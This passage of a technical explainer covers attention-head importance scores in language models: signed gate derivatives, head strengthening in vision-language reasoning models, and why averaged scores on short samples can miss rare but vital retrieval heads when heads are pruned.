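A gate can also go above 1, which strengthens a head. The sign of the derivative then matters, because it is negative for heads worth strengthening and positive for harmful ones. In their work on models that reason about images, Lu and colleagues suggest keeping the sign for this reason.

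The first-order estimate should be more accurate for raising a head's gate from 1 to 1.3 than for pruning the head. Pruning moves the gate by 1 instead of 0.3, and the error due to curvature grows with the square of the distance. With the same curvature, the error from raising the gate is about 9% as large. If the derivative is $-0.2$, raising the gate to 1.3 should lower the loss by about 0.06.

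Lu and colleagues use the derivatives to illustrate individual cases, such as a model wrongly concluding that a text addressed to Brezhnev was meant for Gorbachev, but not to choose which heads to strengthen. They choose those heads by layer and by how much of their attention goes to the image. In one of their models, Ocean-R1, they multiply the outputs of early heads that attend strongly to the image by 1.16 and those of heads that attend almost only to text by 1.30.

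Accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points across three models and five benchmarks. The layer boundaries were chosen by comparing results on some of the same benchmarks, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. Either way, the gain isn't evidence for signed gate scores.

Using the signs directly would be difficult because the derivative depends on the correct token, which is unknown when the model is in use. One would have to average the derivative over examples with known answers and hope that the same heads help on new ones. This average would be close to zero for every head on ordinary training text, as explained earlier, but it might not be on examples that the model gets wrong. A collection of known hallucinations would therefore be more useful for finding heads to strengthen or weaken.

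### Rare but vital heads

Some heads matter greatly on a small share of texts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identifies *retrieval heads*, which copy information from earlier in a long prompt to the output. They are the main reason models can find a single fact hidden in a long document, and also matter for reasoning tasks that need exact details from the prompt. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024), masking the heads with the highest retrieval scores consistently hurt performance more than masking the same number of random heads.

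An average over ordinary text could easily miss such heads. Suppose a retrieval head has a derivative of $-2$ on 1% of passages and 0 on the rest, while another head has a derivative of $-0.05$ on every passage. Their importance scores are 0.02 and 0.05, so pruning removes the retrieval head first. In a random sample of 32 passages, there is a 72% chance that the retrieval head's derivative is 0 on every passage, which would give it a score of 0.

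Averaging the loss over a passage's tokens dilutes the effect further. If one token in 1,000 depends on retrieval, a derivative of $-2$ for that token contributes only $-0.002$ to the derivative of the average loss.

Short samples make it impossible to detect retrieval over long distances. Ma and colleagues score LLaMA on samples of 128 tokens, and Dewage and colleagues use 512, so neither can show whether a head retrieves facts from thousands of tokens back. If such a head is removed, perplexity on ordinary text might not reveal the damage, since the affected tokens are rare. In the memorisation study by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, for instance, removing heads slightly improved perplexity on Wikipedia text while most of the memorised passages disappeared.

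The Fisher score gives more weight to rare but large effects, so it would rank the retrieval head higher in the first example. But it can't help if the scoring data has no passages that need retrieval.

A safer approach is to score the heads separately on each kind of prompt that matters, including long documents, and keep any head that scores highly on at least one. This leaves fewer heads to prune and requires knowing in advance what people will use the model for. Even the choice of retrieval data has some effect on which heads are identified as important. When *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* compared the retrieval heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on real and synthetic versions of a question-answering task, the overlap was at least 76% but not complete.
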